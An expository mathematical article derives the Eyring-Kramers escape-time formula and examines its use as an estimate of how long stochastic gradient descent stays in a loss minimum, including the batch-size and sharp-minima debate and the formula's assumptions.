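# The Eyring-Kramers formula as an estimate of how long SGD takes to leave a minimum

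## SGD as random motion on a loss surface

The Eyring-Kramers formula gives the mean time it takes a particle under constant random jolts to cross from one minimum of a potential to another. It comes from the study of chemical reaction rates. Berglund (2011) recounts in *Kramers' law* that van 't Hoff proposed, and Arrhenius justified, a waiting time that grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. Eyring in 1935 and Kramers in 1940 supplied the factor in front of the exponential, but the formula was not fully proved until 2004.

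Engineers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many small steps against a gradient estimated from a random batch of examples. The estimate is noisy, so the parameters jitter as they descend, and enough jitter might carry them out of one minimum and into another. Dai and Zhu (2018), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used the Eyring-Kramers formula to estimate how long that takes, replacing the potential with the training loss and the steps with a continuous random motion.

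### Minima, saddles and curvature

Collect the d adjustable parameters of a network in a vector θ. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network fits its N training examples, as an average of one term per example:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ Lₙ(θ).

Dai and Zhu take the average over the whole population from which the examples come, whereas repeated passes through the training set descend the average over that set. L can be pictured as a height above the space of parameters. Its gradient ∇L points in the direction of steepest ascent and is zero at minima, maxima and saddles. These can be told apart using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along d perpendicular directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a minimum, and if any is negative, the surface falls away in some direction.

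A surface with two parameters, u and v, shows everything the formula needs:

L(u, v) = ¼(u² − 1)² + (3/2)v².

The loss L has minima at x = (−1, 0) and y = (1, 0), both at height 0, and a saddle between them at z = (0, 0), at height ¼. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 3u² − 1 and 3, so the curvatures are 2 and 3 at either minimum and −1 and 3 at the saddle. From z, the loss falls towards both minima and rises on either side, as on a mountain pass. The barrier height H = L(z) − L(x) is ¼.

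The determinant of the Hessian is the product of its eigenvalues, the curvatures λᵢ. In the example, it is 6 at each minimum and −3 at the saddle. The determinant at a minimum measures how narrow the valley is. Near x, the region where the loss is within a small height h of its value at x is an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2h/λᵢ), and its volume is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant. Replacing the 3/2 in the example with 150 raises the determinant at x a hundredfold, to 600. This region then has a tenth of the volume, though the barrier is as high as before. *On Large Batch Training and Sharp Minima* (Dai and Zhu, 2021), a revised version of their work, defines the sharpness of a minimum as this determinant, so a larger value means a sharper minimum.

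On a realistic surface, many paths lead from x to y. Berglund's rule for finding the relevant pass is to compare the highest loss along each continuous path and choose the path where it is smallest. The highest point on that path is the saddle z. In the standard case, the surface curves down from z in exactly one direction. If it curved down in two, a path could go around z at a lower loss, so z would not be the highest point on the path the rule selects.

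### The SGD update and its noise

At step k, SGD draws a batch Bₖ of M examples at random and changes the parameters to

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − (γ/M) Σ ∇Lₙ(θₖ), with the sum over the examples n in Bₖ.

γ is the learning rate. The batch gradient equals the true gradient ∇L on average, and the batch size M controls how far it scatters around that average. σσᵀ denotes the covariance matrix of the gradient of a single randomly drawn example. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries are the covariances between them. When the draws are independent, covariances add, so the sum of M gradients has covariance Mσσᵀ. Dividing the sum by M divides its covariance by M², which leaves σσᵀ/M. Quadrupling the batch size therefore reduces the variance to a quarter and the typical error to half.

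Training programs usually draw a batch without replacement, so no example appears in it twice. Hu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent*, derived the exact factor for a batch of M examples drawn this way from N, which is 1/M − 1/N instead of 1/M. It is zero when the batch is the whole data set, as it should be. The correction is half a percent for 256 examples out of 50,000 and ten percent for a tenth of the data, so 1/M is a good enough approximation in both cases.

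### The diffusion that stands in for SGD

Brownian motion, written W, is a continuous random path. Over any interval of length Δt its displacement in each coordinate is Gaussian with mean zero and variance Δt, whatever the path did before. The typical displacement thus grows like √Δt. A diffusion is a motion that combines such a path with a steady drift, and the one that Dai and Zhu substitute for SGD is

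dX = −∇L(X) dt + √(γ/M) σ(X) dW.

Here X replaces θ. The first term moves X downhill, and the second moves it randomly. (The letters above follow Berglund; Dai and Zhu use W for the parameters and B for the Brownian motion.)

The factor √(γ/M) looks odd until one cuts time into short intervals, as Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, did to match the two processes. Over an interval Δt the diffusion moves by roughly

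−Δt ∇L + √Δt · √(γ/M) σZ,

where Z is a standard Gaussian vector. Now set Δt = γ. The pull becomes −γ∇L and the shake becomes (γ/√M)σZ, which are the mean and the scatter of one SGD step. Batch noise need not be Gaussian, but by the central limit theorem an average over many examples comes close. The match concerns distributions and not single paths, and Li and colleagues established it for a fixed stretch of time as γ shrinks; whether it survives the long waits before a rare escape is a separate matter.

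The classical formula also wants isotropic noise, meaning noise of equal strength in every direction. In symbols σσᵀ = βI, where I is the identity matrix and β is the variance of any one coordinate of a single example's gradient. Dai and Zhu make this assumption "for simplicity". The noise term is then √(γβ/M) dW, and the standard form in Berglund's review is

dX = −∇L(X) dt + √(2ε) dW.

Equating the two coefficients gives 2ε = γβ/M, or

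ε = γβ/(2M).

The quantity ε is the noise strength, and it plays the role of temperature. If β is constant and the motion runs long enough, X settles into a stationary distribution with density proportional to e^(−L/ε), the Boltzmann distribution. In the two-parameter example with ε = 0.025, H/ε is 10, and the density at the pass is about 1/22,000 of the density at the minimum. The mean crossing time in the Eyring-Kramers formula grows as the inverse of that fraction, e^(H/ε). Doubling only the batch size halves ε and so doubles the exponent, but doubling the learning rate as well leaves both unchanged.

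Much of the literature drops β and calls γ/M the temperature. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) defines an "effective temperature" as exactly this ratio, while *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) uses a temperature that is only proportional to it, and only for roughly isotropic noise. The shorthand does little harm when comparing two runs on the same surface. Estimating an escape time in steps requires β, because β is in the exponent, so an estimate of β that is twice the true value turns e²⁰ into e¹⁰. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) also raises a physical objection to using a single temperature. It accepts that a higher learning rate or a smaller batch makes barrier crossing easier, but warns that the analogy with thermal escape fails for the mean-square loss,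 where the strength of the noise varies with the loss itself.

### Diffusion time, steps and epochs

Setting Δt = γ means that one SGD step lasts γ units of diffusion time, so a time τ corresponds to τ/γ steps. Each step uses M examples, and an epoch, which is a full pass through the data, uses N. A time τ therefore corresponds to τM/(γN) epochs.

The settings of Dai and Zhu's own 2018 experiment make a convenient illustration. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with three pairs of learning rate and batch size. For 180 epochs the conversion gives:

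| γ | M | Steps | Diffusion time | ε/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 128 | 84,375 | 844 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 84,375 | 8,438 | 0.0004 |
| 0.2 | 256 | 42,188 | 8,438 | 0.0004 |

The last two runs are equivalent in the diffusion model, although one takes half as many steps. The first run has a tenth of their temperature ε and lasts a tenth as long in diffusion time, because both quantities are proportional to γ/M when the number of epochs is fixed. Increasing the batch size without changing the learning rate or the number of epochs therefore lengthens the wait for an escape and shortens the time available for it. With γ = 0.1 on MNIST, an epoch lasts about 23 units of time in batches of 256 and one unit in batches of 6,000.

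Papers use different units of time. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, count each step as one unit, so their equation has drift −γ∇L and noise γσ/√M. It describes the same motion, but its times are already in steps. Mixing the two conventions gives a time that is wrong by a factor of 1/γ, which is 100 at γ = 0.01. When the learning rate changes during training, diffusion time is the running sum of the learning rates, which *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) calls "intrinsic time".

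### Large batches and sharp minima

An observation from 2016 prompted Dai and Zhu's work. Large batches let many processors share the work of each step, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained this way did worse on new data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks on image and speech data, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They ran each experiment from five random starting points until the loss stopped improving. Both batch sizes fitted the training data about equally well, but large batches gave lower test accuracy on all six networks. For a shallow convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.3%.

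Keskar and colleagues then looked at the shape of the loss surface around the solutions. They let each parameter w move by at most 0.001 × (1 + |w|) and searched the resulting box for the highest loss. They expressed the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. For the same CIFAR-10 network, this relative rise was 29% after small-batch training and 707% after large-batch training. Across the six networks, the relative rise was about 9 to 220 times as large after large-batch training as after small-batch training.

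Keskar and colleagues' explanation was that gradient noise pushes the parameters out of sharp minima until they reach a minimum flat enough to hold them, and that large batches produce too little noise for this. In an experiment consistent with this idea, they trained with batches of 256 for 100 epochs, saved the parameters after each epoch, and started a large-batch run from each saved point. Runs from early points ended in sharp minima with poor test accuracy, while runs from later points ended in flatter minima with good accuracy, as if small-batch training had by then reached the basin of a flat minimum. Small-batch solutions also lay 3 to 10 times farther from the starting point than large-batch ones. They left open whether one can prove that large-batch training tends towards sharp minima.

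Dai and Zhu proposed the escape time as an explanation for how the batch size M affects which minima SGD stays in. When M is large, e^(H/ε) is so large that SGD stays even in a sharp minimum for the length of any realistic run. When M is small, SGD stays for long only in a minimum with a small Hessian determinant.

The evidence from 2016 is compatible with this account but does not test it closely. Keskar and colleagues plotted the loss along lines between small-batch and large-batch solutions, but they did not measure how long any crossing took. Their main runs used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each coordinate of the step, although large-batch runs with plain SGD gave similar results. Their measure of sharpness follows the largest curvature, while the determinant is the product of all the curvatures. This difference could matter a good deal because the loss around the sharp solutions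 rose steeply in only about 5% of directions.

Hu and colleagues came closer to a test. Training on MNIST by SGD without momentum, they confirmed that the parameters moved farther with batches of 128 than with batches of 2,048 after the same number of steps. They then added isotropic Gaussian noise to the large-batch gradients to replace the noise that the larger batch had averaged out. The results stayed close to those of ordinary large-batch training, and they concluded that compensating for the larger batch required "more elaborate noise". If a lack of isotropic noise fully explained the difference between large and small batches, adding it should have helped more.

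Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, again found on two networks that sharpness and the gap between training and test performance move together as the batch size changes. But there is now another possible explanation besides escape over a barrier. With learning rate γ, a gradient step along a direction of curvature λ multiplies the distance from the bottom of the valley by 1 − γλ, so the steps overshoot by more and more once λ exceeds 2/γ. In full-batch training, the largest curvature tends to rise to this limit and stay near it. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, showed how batch noise keeps the largest curvature below the limit, by a margin that grows with the variance of the noise along the direction of largest curvature. Their predictions agreed with measurements on several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10.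 Their mechanism involves no barrier and no second minimum, so small batches would produce flatter solutions even if SGD never left the valley it first entered.

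## The Eyring-Kramers formula and its derivation

The Eyring-Kramers formula, on which Dai and Zhu's account rests, concerns the diffusion in its standard form,

dX = −∇L(X) dt + √(2ε) dW,

started at the minimum x. The escape time is the random time until X first comes within a small distance of the neighbouring minimum y. If ε is small compared with the barrier height H, the mean escape time is approximately

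(2π / |λ₁(z)|) · √( |det ∇²L(z)| / det ∇²L(x) ) · e^(H/ε),

where ∇²L is the Hessian and λ₁(z) is its single negative eigenvalue at the saddle z.

The part in front of the exponential is the prefactor. It depends only on the curvatures at x and z, so neither the distance between the minima nor the course of the valleys between them matters. The drift −∇L is a velocity, which gives a curvature the dimension of one over time and makes the prefactor a time. With one parameter, the determinants are ordinary second derivatives and the formula becomes

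2π / √( L″(x) |L″(z)| ) · e^(H/ε).

The Eyring-Kramers formula needs only two points of the surface, so it is useful where direct simulation is impractical. Simulations of molecules advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, while the events of interest take from a microsecond to several seconds. *Mathematical foundations of Accelerated Molecular Dynamics methods* (Lelièvre, 2018) reviews methods that jump from state to state instead of simulating the wait between jumps, and shows when Eyring-Kramers rates can be used to model the jumps.

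The mean time to leave a minimum has an exact solution when there is only one parameter, and the formula follows from it in a few lines. There is no general solution for more parameters, and *Metastability in reversible diffusion processes I* (Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2004) proved the formula for that case by a different method.

### An equation for the mean time

Suppose a walker on the integers steps left or right with equal probability, and let w(n) be the mean number of steps from n to some target. After one step the walker stands at n − 1 or n + 1 and the problem starts afresh, so

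w(n) = 1 + ½w(n − 1) + ½w(n + 1).

Berglund introduces the method with this walk. It carries over to a diffusion once a short interval dt takes the place of a step.

Let w(u) now be the mean time that the diffusion takes from u to a point b close to y, with x on the left and y on the right. During dt the displacement dX has mean −L′(u) dt and mean square 2ε dt. The mean time from u is dt plus the average of w(u + dX). Expanding w to second order gives

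w(u) = dt + w(u) − L′(u)w′(u) dt + εw″(u) dt.

The second-order term stays because a Brownian displacement has size √dt and its square has size dt. Cancelling w(u) and dividing by dt leaves

εw″(u) − L′(u)w′(u) = −1.

Two boundary conditions determine the solution. The wait ends at b, so w(b) = 0. The loss rises without limit far to the left, so nothing escapes in that direction and e^(−L/ε)w′ tends to 0 there.

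Multiplying the equation by e^(−L/ε)/ε turns its left side into the derivative of a product:

( e^(−L(u)/ε) w′(u) )′ = −(1/ε) e^(−L(u)/ε).

Integrating from −∞ to s yields w′(s), and integrating that from u to b yields

w(u) = (1/ε) ∫ᵤᵇ e^(L(s)/ε) ( ∫₋∞ˢ e^(−L(r)/ε) dr ) ds.

This holds for every ε. Hänggi, Talkner and Borkovec (1990), in *Reaction-rate theory*, credit such a double integral to Pontryagin, Andronov and Vitt, who published it in 1933.

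### Laplace's method at the minimum and at the saddle

For small ε both exponentials have sharp peaks. In the valley around x, e^(−L(r)/ε) is largest at x itself, and between the two minima e^(L(s)/ε) is largest at z. Laplace's method replaces the exponent near each peak with a parabola, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one:

∫ e^(−λr²/(2ε)) dr = √(2πε/λ).

Only values of s near z contribute much to the outer integral. For these, the inner integral covers the whole valley around x and comes to

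e^(−L(x)/ε) √(2πε/L″(x)).

The outer integral contributes

e^(L(z)/ε) √(2πε/|L″(z)|).

The product of the two square roots is 2πε/√(L″(x)|L″(z)|). The ε in this product cancels the 1/ε in front of the double integral, leaving the one-dimensional formula.

The exact starting point u and endpoint b matter little because they are only the limits of the outer integral. As long as u lies well to the left of z and b lies beyond the peak, the range of integration contains the whole peak, and the mean time stays nearly the same. If b is the saddle itself, the range contains only half the peak and the mean time halves. Hänggi and colleagues explain that a particle that has just reached the top has an even chance of falling back. Some published formulas therefore have π where this one has 2π. Bovier and colleagues point to one that gives the time to reach the saddle, whereas theirs gives the time to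 pass through it.

### A worked example

Take the quartic double well

L(u) = ¼(u² − 1)²,

which is the earlier two-parameter surface cut along v = 0. The barrier height is still ¼, and the curvatures of 2 at the minimum and −1 at the saddle give a prefactor of 2π/√2, or about 4.44.

At ε = 0.05, the exponent H/ε is 5 and the exponential is about 148, so the mean escape time is about 659. Doubling the batch size alone would halve ε to 0.025, which raises the exponent to 10, the exponential to about 22,000, and the mean escape time to about 97,900, roughly 148 times as long.

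Movement within the valley is far quicker than escape. Without noise, the distance between a particle near x and the minimum shrinks by a factor of e in half a unit of time. At ε = 0.05, the mean wait to escape is more than 1,300 times as long. The Gaussian peaks at x and z have standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.22 at this ε, and the two points are 1 apart. The peaks barely overlap, so Laplace's method can treat them separately.

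### What Arrhenius, Eyring and Kramers each contributed

The exponential is the oldest part of the formula. In 1889 Arrhenius studied how temperature affects how fast sugar breaks down in acid. Pollak and Talkner (2005), in *Reaction rate theory*, call him the father of the subject because he postulated an "activated sugar", a form present in a small proportion that depends exponentially on temperature. Hänggi and colleagues found that Arrhenius's paper contains no Arrhenius plots.

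For decades the prefactor received less attention, since most studies compared the rates of different reactions and the prefactor dropped out. Eyring's 1935 paper offered a way to calculate it for a molecule of many atoms. He assumed that molecules at the pass are in thermal equilibrium with molecules in the well. The rate is then a universal frequency, proportional to the temperature, multiplied by a ratio of partition functions, which measure how much room thermal motion has at the pass and in the well. If the energy is quadratic near both points, the classical partition functions are Gaussian integrals, and their ratio contains the ratio of determinants. The argument was heuristic and counted every crossing as final. Eyring could correct for molecules that turn back only by inserting an extra factor by hand.

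Kramers (1940), in *Brownian motion in a field of force and the diffusion model*, replaced the assumption of equilibrium at the pass with an explicit motion. His particle moves along a line in a potential and feels friction and random thermal forces. He imagined a well that is always full and a steady trickle of particles over the barrier, and he divided the number crossing per unit of time by the number in the well. When friction is strong, the particle forgets its velocity almost at once and only its position matters, as in the diffusion that stands in for SGD. For this case his escape rate is

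(2πωω′/η) e^(−Q/T),

with Q the barrier height, T the temperature, η the friction, and ω and ω′ the frequencies that belong to the curvatures at the bottom and at the top. Setting η = 1, (2πω)² = L″(x) and (2πω′)² = |L″(z)| and taking the inverse gives the one-dimensional formula above.

Kramers also wanted the barrier to be high enough that Q/T, which is H/ε here, is at least about 5. With a lower barrier, particles do not settle into a Boltzmann distribution around the minimum before they leave, so an escape rate has no clear meaning. In the quartic example, ε = 0.05 gives H/ε = 5, which is at this limit.

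Farkas had already obtained Kramers's result for strong friction in 1927, while studying how droplets form in supersaturated vapour. He also divided a flow by a population, an idea he attributed to Szilard. Becker and Döring published a version in 1935. Hänggi and colleagues find it curious that Kramers cited none of this work. Kramers added the treatment of weaker friction, which has no counterpart in a diffusion without velocity.

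Eyring's theory covered many dimensions but did not describe the motion, which Kramers described only in one dimension. Pollak and Talkner date the extension of Kramers' theory to several dimensions mainly to the 1970s and 1980s.

### Why a proof took until 2004

By then mathematicians had a rigorous theory of rare events in systems with weak noise. Wentzell and Freidlin had developed it from about 1970 under the name of large deviations. It assigns a cost to every path that departs from the noiseless motion, and it leads to the limit

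ε · log(mean escape time) → H as ε → 0.

This limit proves that the exponent is right but doesn't determine the prefactor, because ε log C tends to zero for every constant C. In the quartic example, the limit would also hold if the prefactor were 444 instead of 4.44.

Physicists and chemists tried to get the prefactor from WKB theory, a technique from quantum mechanics that expands the solution in powers of ε. A change of variables turns the equation for the mean time into one for a quantum particle in the potential

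¼|∇L|² − ½εΔL,

where ΔL is the sum of the second derivatives along the coordinates. The difficulty lies in the shape of this potential. It is close to zero wherever the loss is level, so it has a well at each minimum and another at the saddle. The quartic example has three wells at nearly the same height. No single series is valid across all of them. One has to set up a different series in each region and match them where the regions overlap. That gives the right answer, but as late as 2000 a monograph by Kolokoltsov still listed the justification of the matching among the main open questions of the theory, except in one dimension.

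Bovier and colleagues instead used classical potential theory, the mathematics of electric fields, and extended a method they had first developed for Markov chains, which jump between discrete states. Berglund describes a second proof from the same period, in which Helffer, Klein and Nier made WKB theory work by applying it to a more general operator, the Witten Laplacian. Their method also gives further terms in the prefactor's expansion in powers of ε, which are not easy to obtain from potential theory.

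### Many dimensions: the mass of the well divided by a capacity

Suppose particles are released steadily from a small ball C around x, and each is removed when it reaches a small ball D around y. Once the numbers are steady, the mean escape time is the number of particles under way divided by the number that arrive per unit of time. Likewise, if a shop holds 60 customers on average and two leave every minute, the average visit lasts 30 minutes. Farkas and Kramers used this method, and Bovier and colleagues made it precise.

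They needed the steady density of particles. Let h(θ) be the probability that the diffusion, started at θ, reaches C before D. Up to a constant, the density is

h(θ) e^(−L(θ)/ε).

The exponential is the Boltzmann distribution. The factor h restricts it to particles that last touched C and not D. A diffusion that drifts down a gradient has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time, so the probability of having come from C without touching D since is equal to the probability of reaching C before D. The mean escape time is then

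∫ h e^(−L/ε) dθ / cap(C, D),

where the flow in the denominator is the capacity:

cap(C, D) = ε ∫ |∇h|² e^(−L/ε) dθ, taken over the space outside the balls.

The name "capacity" comes from electrostatics, where h would be the voltage in the space between a conductor C held at 1 and a conductor D held at 0. The capacity is easier to picture as the current that one volt drives from C to D through a material of conductivity εe^(−L/ε). This material conducts well in the valleys and badly on high ground, so nearly all the voltage drop occurs at the pass.

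Strictly, the quotient is an average over starting points on the surface of C. For a Markov chain, C can be the single state x, but in two or more dimensions a diffusion never returns to an exact point, so C has to be a ball. Bovier and colleagues used Harnack and Hölder estimates, which limit how much the solution of such an equation can vary over a short distance, to show that the mean time is almost constant across a ball of radius ε. The average is therefore close to the mean time from x.

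**The mass.** In the valley around x, h is almost exactly 1. The numerator is therefore the integral of e^(−L/ε) over that valley. Near x the loss is quadratic with curvatures λ₁(x), …, λ_d(x), and the integral splits into d one-dimensional Gaussian integrals, each equal to √(2πε/λᵢ(x)). Their product gives

mass ≈ e^(−L(x)/ε) (2πε)^(d/2) / √det ∇²L(x).

The valley around y contributes almost nothing, even if it is the deeper one, because h is small enough there to more than offset the larger Boltzmann factor.

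**The capacity.** Near the saddle, let s measure distance along the direction in which the surface curves down, and let t₂, …, t_d measure distance across it. Then

L ≈ L(z) − ½|λ₁(z)|s² + ½ Σ λᵢ(z)tᵢ², with the sum over i = 2, …, d.

The voltage h falls from 1 to 0 along s and hardly changes across the pass. As in one dimension, its slope is proportional to e^(L/ε) along the line, which makes it a Gaussian in s. The total drop has to be 1, so the slope has size e^(−|λ₁(z)|s²/(2ε))/ℓ, where ℓ = √(2πε/|λ₁(z)|). Substituting this into the capacity leaves one Gaussian integral for each direction, and the result is

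cap ≈ εe^(−L(z)/ε) · A/ℓ, where A is the product of √(2πε/λᵢ(z)) over i = 2, …, d.

This is the rule for a wire, conductivity times cross-section divided by length. The conductivity is that of the material at the saddle, A is the effective cross-section of the pass, and ℓ is its effective length. Written with the determinant, the same quantity is

cap ≈ e^(−L(z)/ε) · (|λ₁(z)|/2π) · (2πε)^(d/2) / √|det ∇²L(z)|.

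Dividing the mass by the capacity gives the formula. The two Boltzmann factors combine into e^(H/ε). The determinant at x is in the denominator because a narrow well holds little mass, and the determinant at z is in the numerator because a narrow pass lets little through. The factor 2π/|λ₁(z)| comes from the length of the pass. The powers of 2πε from each dimension cancel, so the prefactor does not depend on the noise.

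The two-parameter surface with curvatures 2 and 3 at x and −1 and 3 at z serves as a check. At ε = 0.05 the mass is 0.1283. The pass has an effective width of 0.324 and an effective length of 0.560, and its capacity is 0.0001945. Dividing the mass by the capacity gives a time of about 659, the same as with one parameter. The additional direction has curvature 3 at both points, so it narrows the well and the pass by the same factor and doesn't change the time.

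### From the calculation to the theorem

The calculation of the capacity relied on a guess for the form of h near the saddle. To turn the calculation into a proof, Bovier and colleagues used Dirichlet's principle: among all functions equal to 1 on C and 0 on D, the true h minimizes the integral in the capacity. Evaluating the integral with the guessed function therefore gives an upper bound on the capacity.

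The lower bound took more work. They discarded the integral outside a small box around z and kept only the slope along s inside it. Both steps can only reduce the value. This left a separate one-dimensional problem on each line through the box. To solve these problems, they used crude estimates of the capacity to show that h is near 1 where each line enters the box and near 0 where it leaves. The sides of the box are proportional to √(ε|ln ε|), a little more than the width of the Gaussian peaks, so the peaks fit inside while the cubic terms of the loss remain negligible. The upper and lower bounds agree up to a factor that tends to 1 as ε goes to zero.

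If several passes have the same height, their capacities add, so two identical passes halve the mean exit time. The sequel, *Metastability in reversible diffusion processes II* (Gayrard, Bovier and Klein, 2005), linked the mean exit times to how fast the diffusion approaches its stationary distribution. When all the minima have different depths, the inverse mean exit times agree to the same precision with the smallest eigenvalues of the diffusion's generator, which are the rates at which probability slowly evens out between the valleys.

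### What the theorem assumes

The theorem of 2004 holds for a fixed loss surface in the limit of vanishing noise, under these conditions:

- The loss has continuous third derivatives.
- Far from the origin, the size of the gradient grows without bound, and so does its excess over 2ΔL.
- There are finitely many minima, and the saddles that matter are isolated points.
- No curvature is zero at any minimum or at any of those saddles.
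- The target stays clear of the saddle and includes a small ball around every other minimum at least as low as x.

The quartic double well meets all of these conditions, but a neural network's loss may not. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, often violates the condition on growth. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights can push the loss ever closer to zero, so the loss falls towards infinity instead of rising. Adding a penalty on large weights can make it rise again. Zero curvatures are a harder problem, because they make a determinant in the formula zero.

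Smoothness fails for networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. Their loss surfaces have creases. A crease does no harm to the leading-order calculation if it stays away from x and z, but one that runs through the pass changes the prefactor. Kramers worked out a case of this kind, a barrier formed by a parabola and its mirror image that meet in a sharp edge. If the slope on either side of the edge is m, the outer integral in the one-dimensional derivation becomes (2ε/m)e^(L(z)/ε), and the mean escape time is

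(2/m) √(2πε/L″(x)) · e^(H/ε).

The exponential is unchanged, but the prefactor now shrinks with √ε. With the quartic example's height of ¼ and curvature of 2 at the minimum, m is 1, and the mean escape time at ε = 0.05 is about 118 instead of 659.

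## The escape-time estimate for SGD with isotropic noise

For SGD with isotropic noise, ε = γβ/(2M). The exponent H/ε in the Eyring-Kramers formula becomes 2MH/(γβ), and the mean escape time is approximately

(2π / |λ₁(z)|) · √( |det ∇²L(z)| / det ∇²L(x) ) · e^(2MH/(γβ)).

This estimate is Theorem 2.2 in Dai and Zhu's 2018 paper and Lemma 2 in their 2021 revision. They took the formula from Berglund and from Bovier and colleagues, and added the substitution that puts the learning rate and batch size into the exponent but not the prefactor. Both versions include an error term. In the 2021 version, ε is the radius of small balls around x and y, not the noise strength.

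Hu and colleagues proved in 2017 that the mean escape time exceeds e^(C/γ), for some positive constant C, once the learning rate is small enough. Because C is unspecified, estimating the number of steps from this bound isn't possible, but one can do so with the full Eyring-Kramers formula if β, H and the curvatures are known.

### From the formula to a number of steps

If γ = 0.1, β = 10, H = 0.02 and |λ₁(z)| = 0.5, and the determinants at x and z are equal in size, the prefactor is 2π/0.5, or about 12.6. With a batch size of 128, ε is 1/256, the exponent is 5.12 and the exponential is about 167. The mean escape time is then about 2,100 units of diffusion time, and dividing by γ gives 21,000 steps. Doubling the batch size to 256 doubles the exponent and so squares the exponential, which becomes about 28,000. The mean escape time rises to about 3.5 million steps.

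On a training set of 60,000 examples, the size of MNIST, these mean waits are 45 epochs with batches of 128 and 15,000 epochs with batches of 256. A run of 180 epochs is four times as long as the first wait but only about an eightieth of the second. Doubling the learning rate along with the batch size brings the mean wait back to 45 epochs.

Sharpness has a much weaker effect in this example. Making the determinant at x a hundred times as large shortens the escape time only tenfold. To cancel the effect of doubling the batch size from 128 to 256, the determinant would have to be 28,000 times as large.

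The estimate depends most on the barrier height, which is hard to know. For the same kind of escape in a network of depth three, *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a barrier of about 0.003 from the loss surface and 0.15 ± 0.05 from experiments. It attributes the gap to corrections that arise in high dimensions. In the example above, with batches of 128, the expected wait would be about 270 steps for a barrier of 0.003 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps for a barrier of 0.15.

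### The premises of the argument about large batches

Dai and Zhu's argument that large batches hold SGD even in sharp minima, and small batches only in flat ones, needs five premises:

1. SGD behaves like the diffusion for the whole of the wait.
2. The gradient noise is isotropic and equally strong everywhere.
3. The noise strength ε is small compared with the barrier height H.
4. No curvature is zero at the minimum x or at the saddle z.
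5. No other minimum interferes with the passage from x to y.

If these hold, the formula gives the mean wait, and the conclusions depend on whether the exponential or the determinant at x dominates it.

**Diffusion.** In their conclusion of 2021, Dai and Zhu acknowledged that the proof of the match between SGD and the diffusion covers only fixed stretches of time when the loss is not convex. They raised this about the limit of infinite time, but it also affects the escape time, because e^(2MH/(γβ)) outgrows every fixed time as γ shrinks. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, likewise note that extending their version of the formula to SGD would require control of the approximation for as long as a transition takes. (This is a different Zhu.)

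Dai and Zhu let β vary with position and inserted its value at x into the formula, but the theorem they cited covers only constant noise. With one parameter and a varying noise strength ε(u), the exponent is the integral of L′(u)/ε(u) from x to z, so it depends on the noise all the way from x to z, not just at x.

Batch noise in a large network cannot be isotropic either. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) point out in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* that the covariance matrix of the noise has rank at most N − 1, where N is the number of training examples, so at any point the noise acts in at most N − 1 directions. The largest network in Dai and Zhu's 2021 experiments had about 15 million weights and 50,000 training images, so at least 299 of every 300 directions had no noise.

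Barbieri and colleagues also derived bounds on the mean exit time that allow for such noise and hold at every noise strength. Their upper bound is exponential in M/γ, provided the noise has some minimum strength along one fixed direction. Their lower bound, for a start at distance r from the minimum and an exit at distance R, is

(R² − r²)/(2εd),

where ε now comes from the largest variance in any direction. This bound grows only in proportion to M. To show that large batches keep SGD in place, one needs a lower bound that grows exponentially, and these results do not supply it. For the mean-square loss, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* even reports an escape rate that follows a power of the learning rate instead of an exponential.

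The **small-noise** premise suits the conclusion about large batches but undermines the one about small batches. The small-batch conclusion needs a small exponential, which requires a small H/ε, and the formula doesn't apply when H/ε is small. In the example, batches of 64 give H/ε = 2.56, about half the minimum that Kramers wanted. The formula still gives a wait of 1,600 steps, but there is no longer a reason to trust its determinant at x. Escape is probably quick, but the small-batch conclusion depends on how sharpness affects the speed of escape, and the formula can't be relied on for that here.

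**Curvature.** The networks that Dai and Zhu trained on MNIST violate the fourth premise because they use batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's input to a standard spread across the batch. Multiplying all the weights that feed into such a layer by a positive constant therefore leaves the output unchanged. The loss is flat in that direction, so one curvature is zero, and so is the determinant.

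**Other minima.** The formula does not depend on the distance between minima, although Dai and Zhu refer to the "nearest" minimum. A third, deeper valley can make the formula inaccurate. Suppose that one in ten departures from x leads into a valley with the same curvatures but a barrier of 0.04 instead of 0.02. With batches of 128, SGD takes an average of 3.5 million steps to leave that valley. This adds about 350,000 steps to a mean time that would otherwise be 21,000, although nine runs in ten never enter the valley.

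### Staying in a sharp minimum and preferring one

Suppose now that all five premises hold. Compare a sharp minimum with a flat one whose determinant is a hundred times smaller, and let both have the same barrier height and the same curvatures at the pass. The ratio of their mean escape times is

√( det(flat) / det(sharp) ) = 1/10.

The batch size has cancelled. With the earlier values for the flat minimum, γ = 0.1 and 60,000 examples, the mean waits in epochs are:

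| M | Sharp minimum | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 192 | 87 | 870 |
| 256 | 1,500 | 15,000 |

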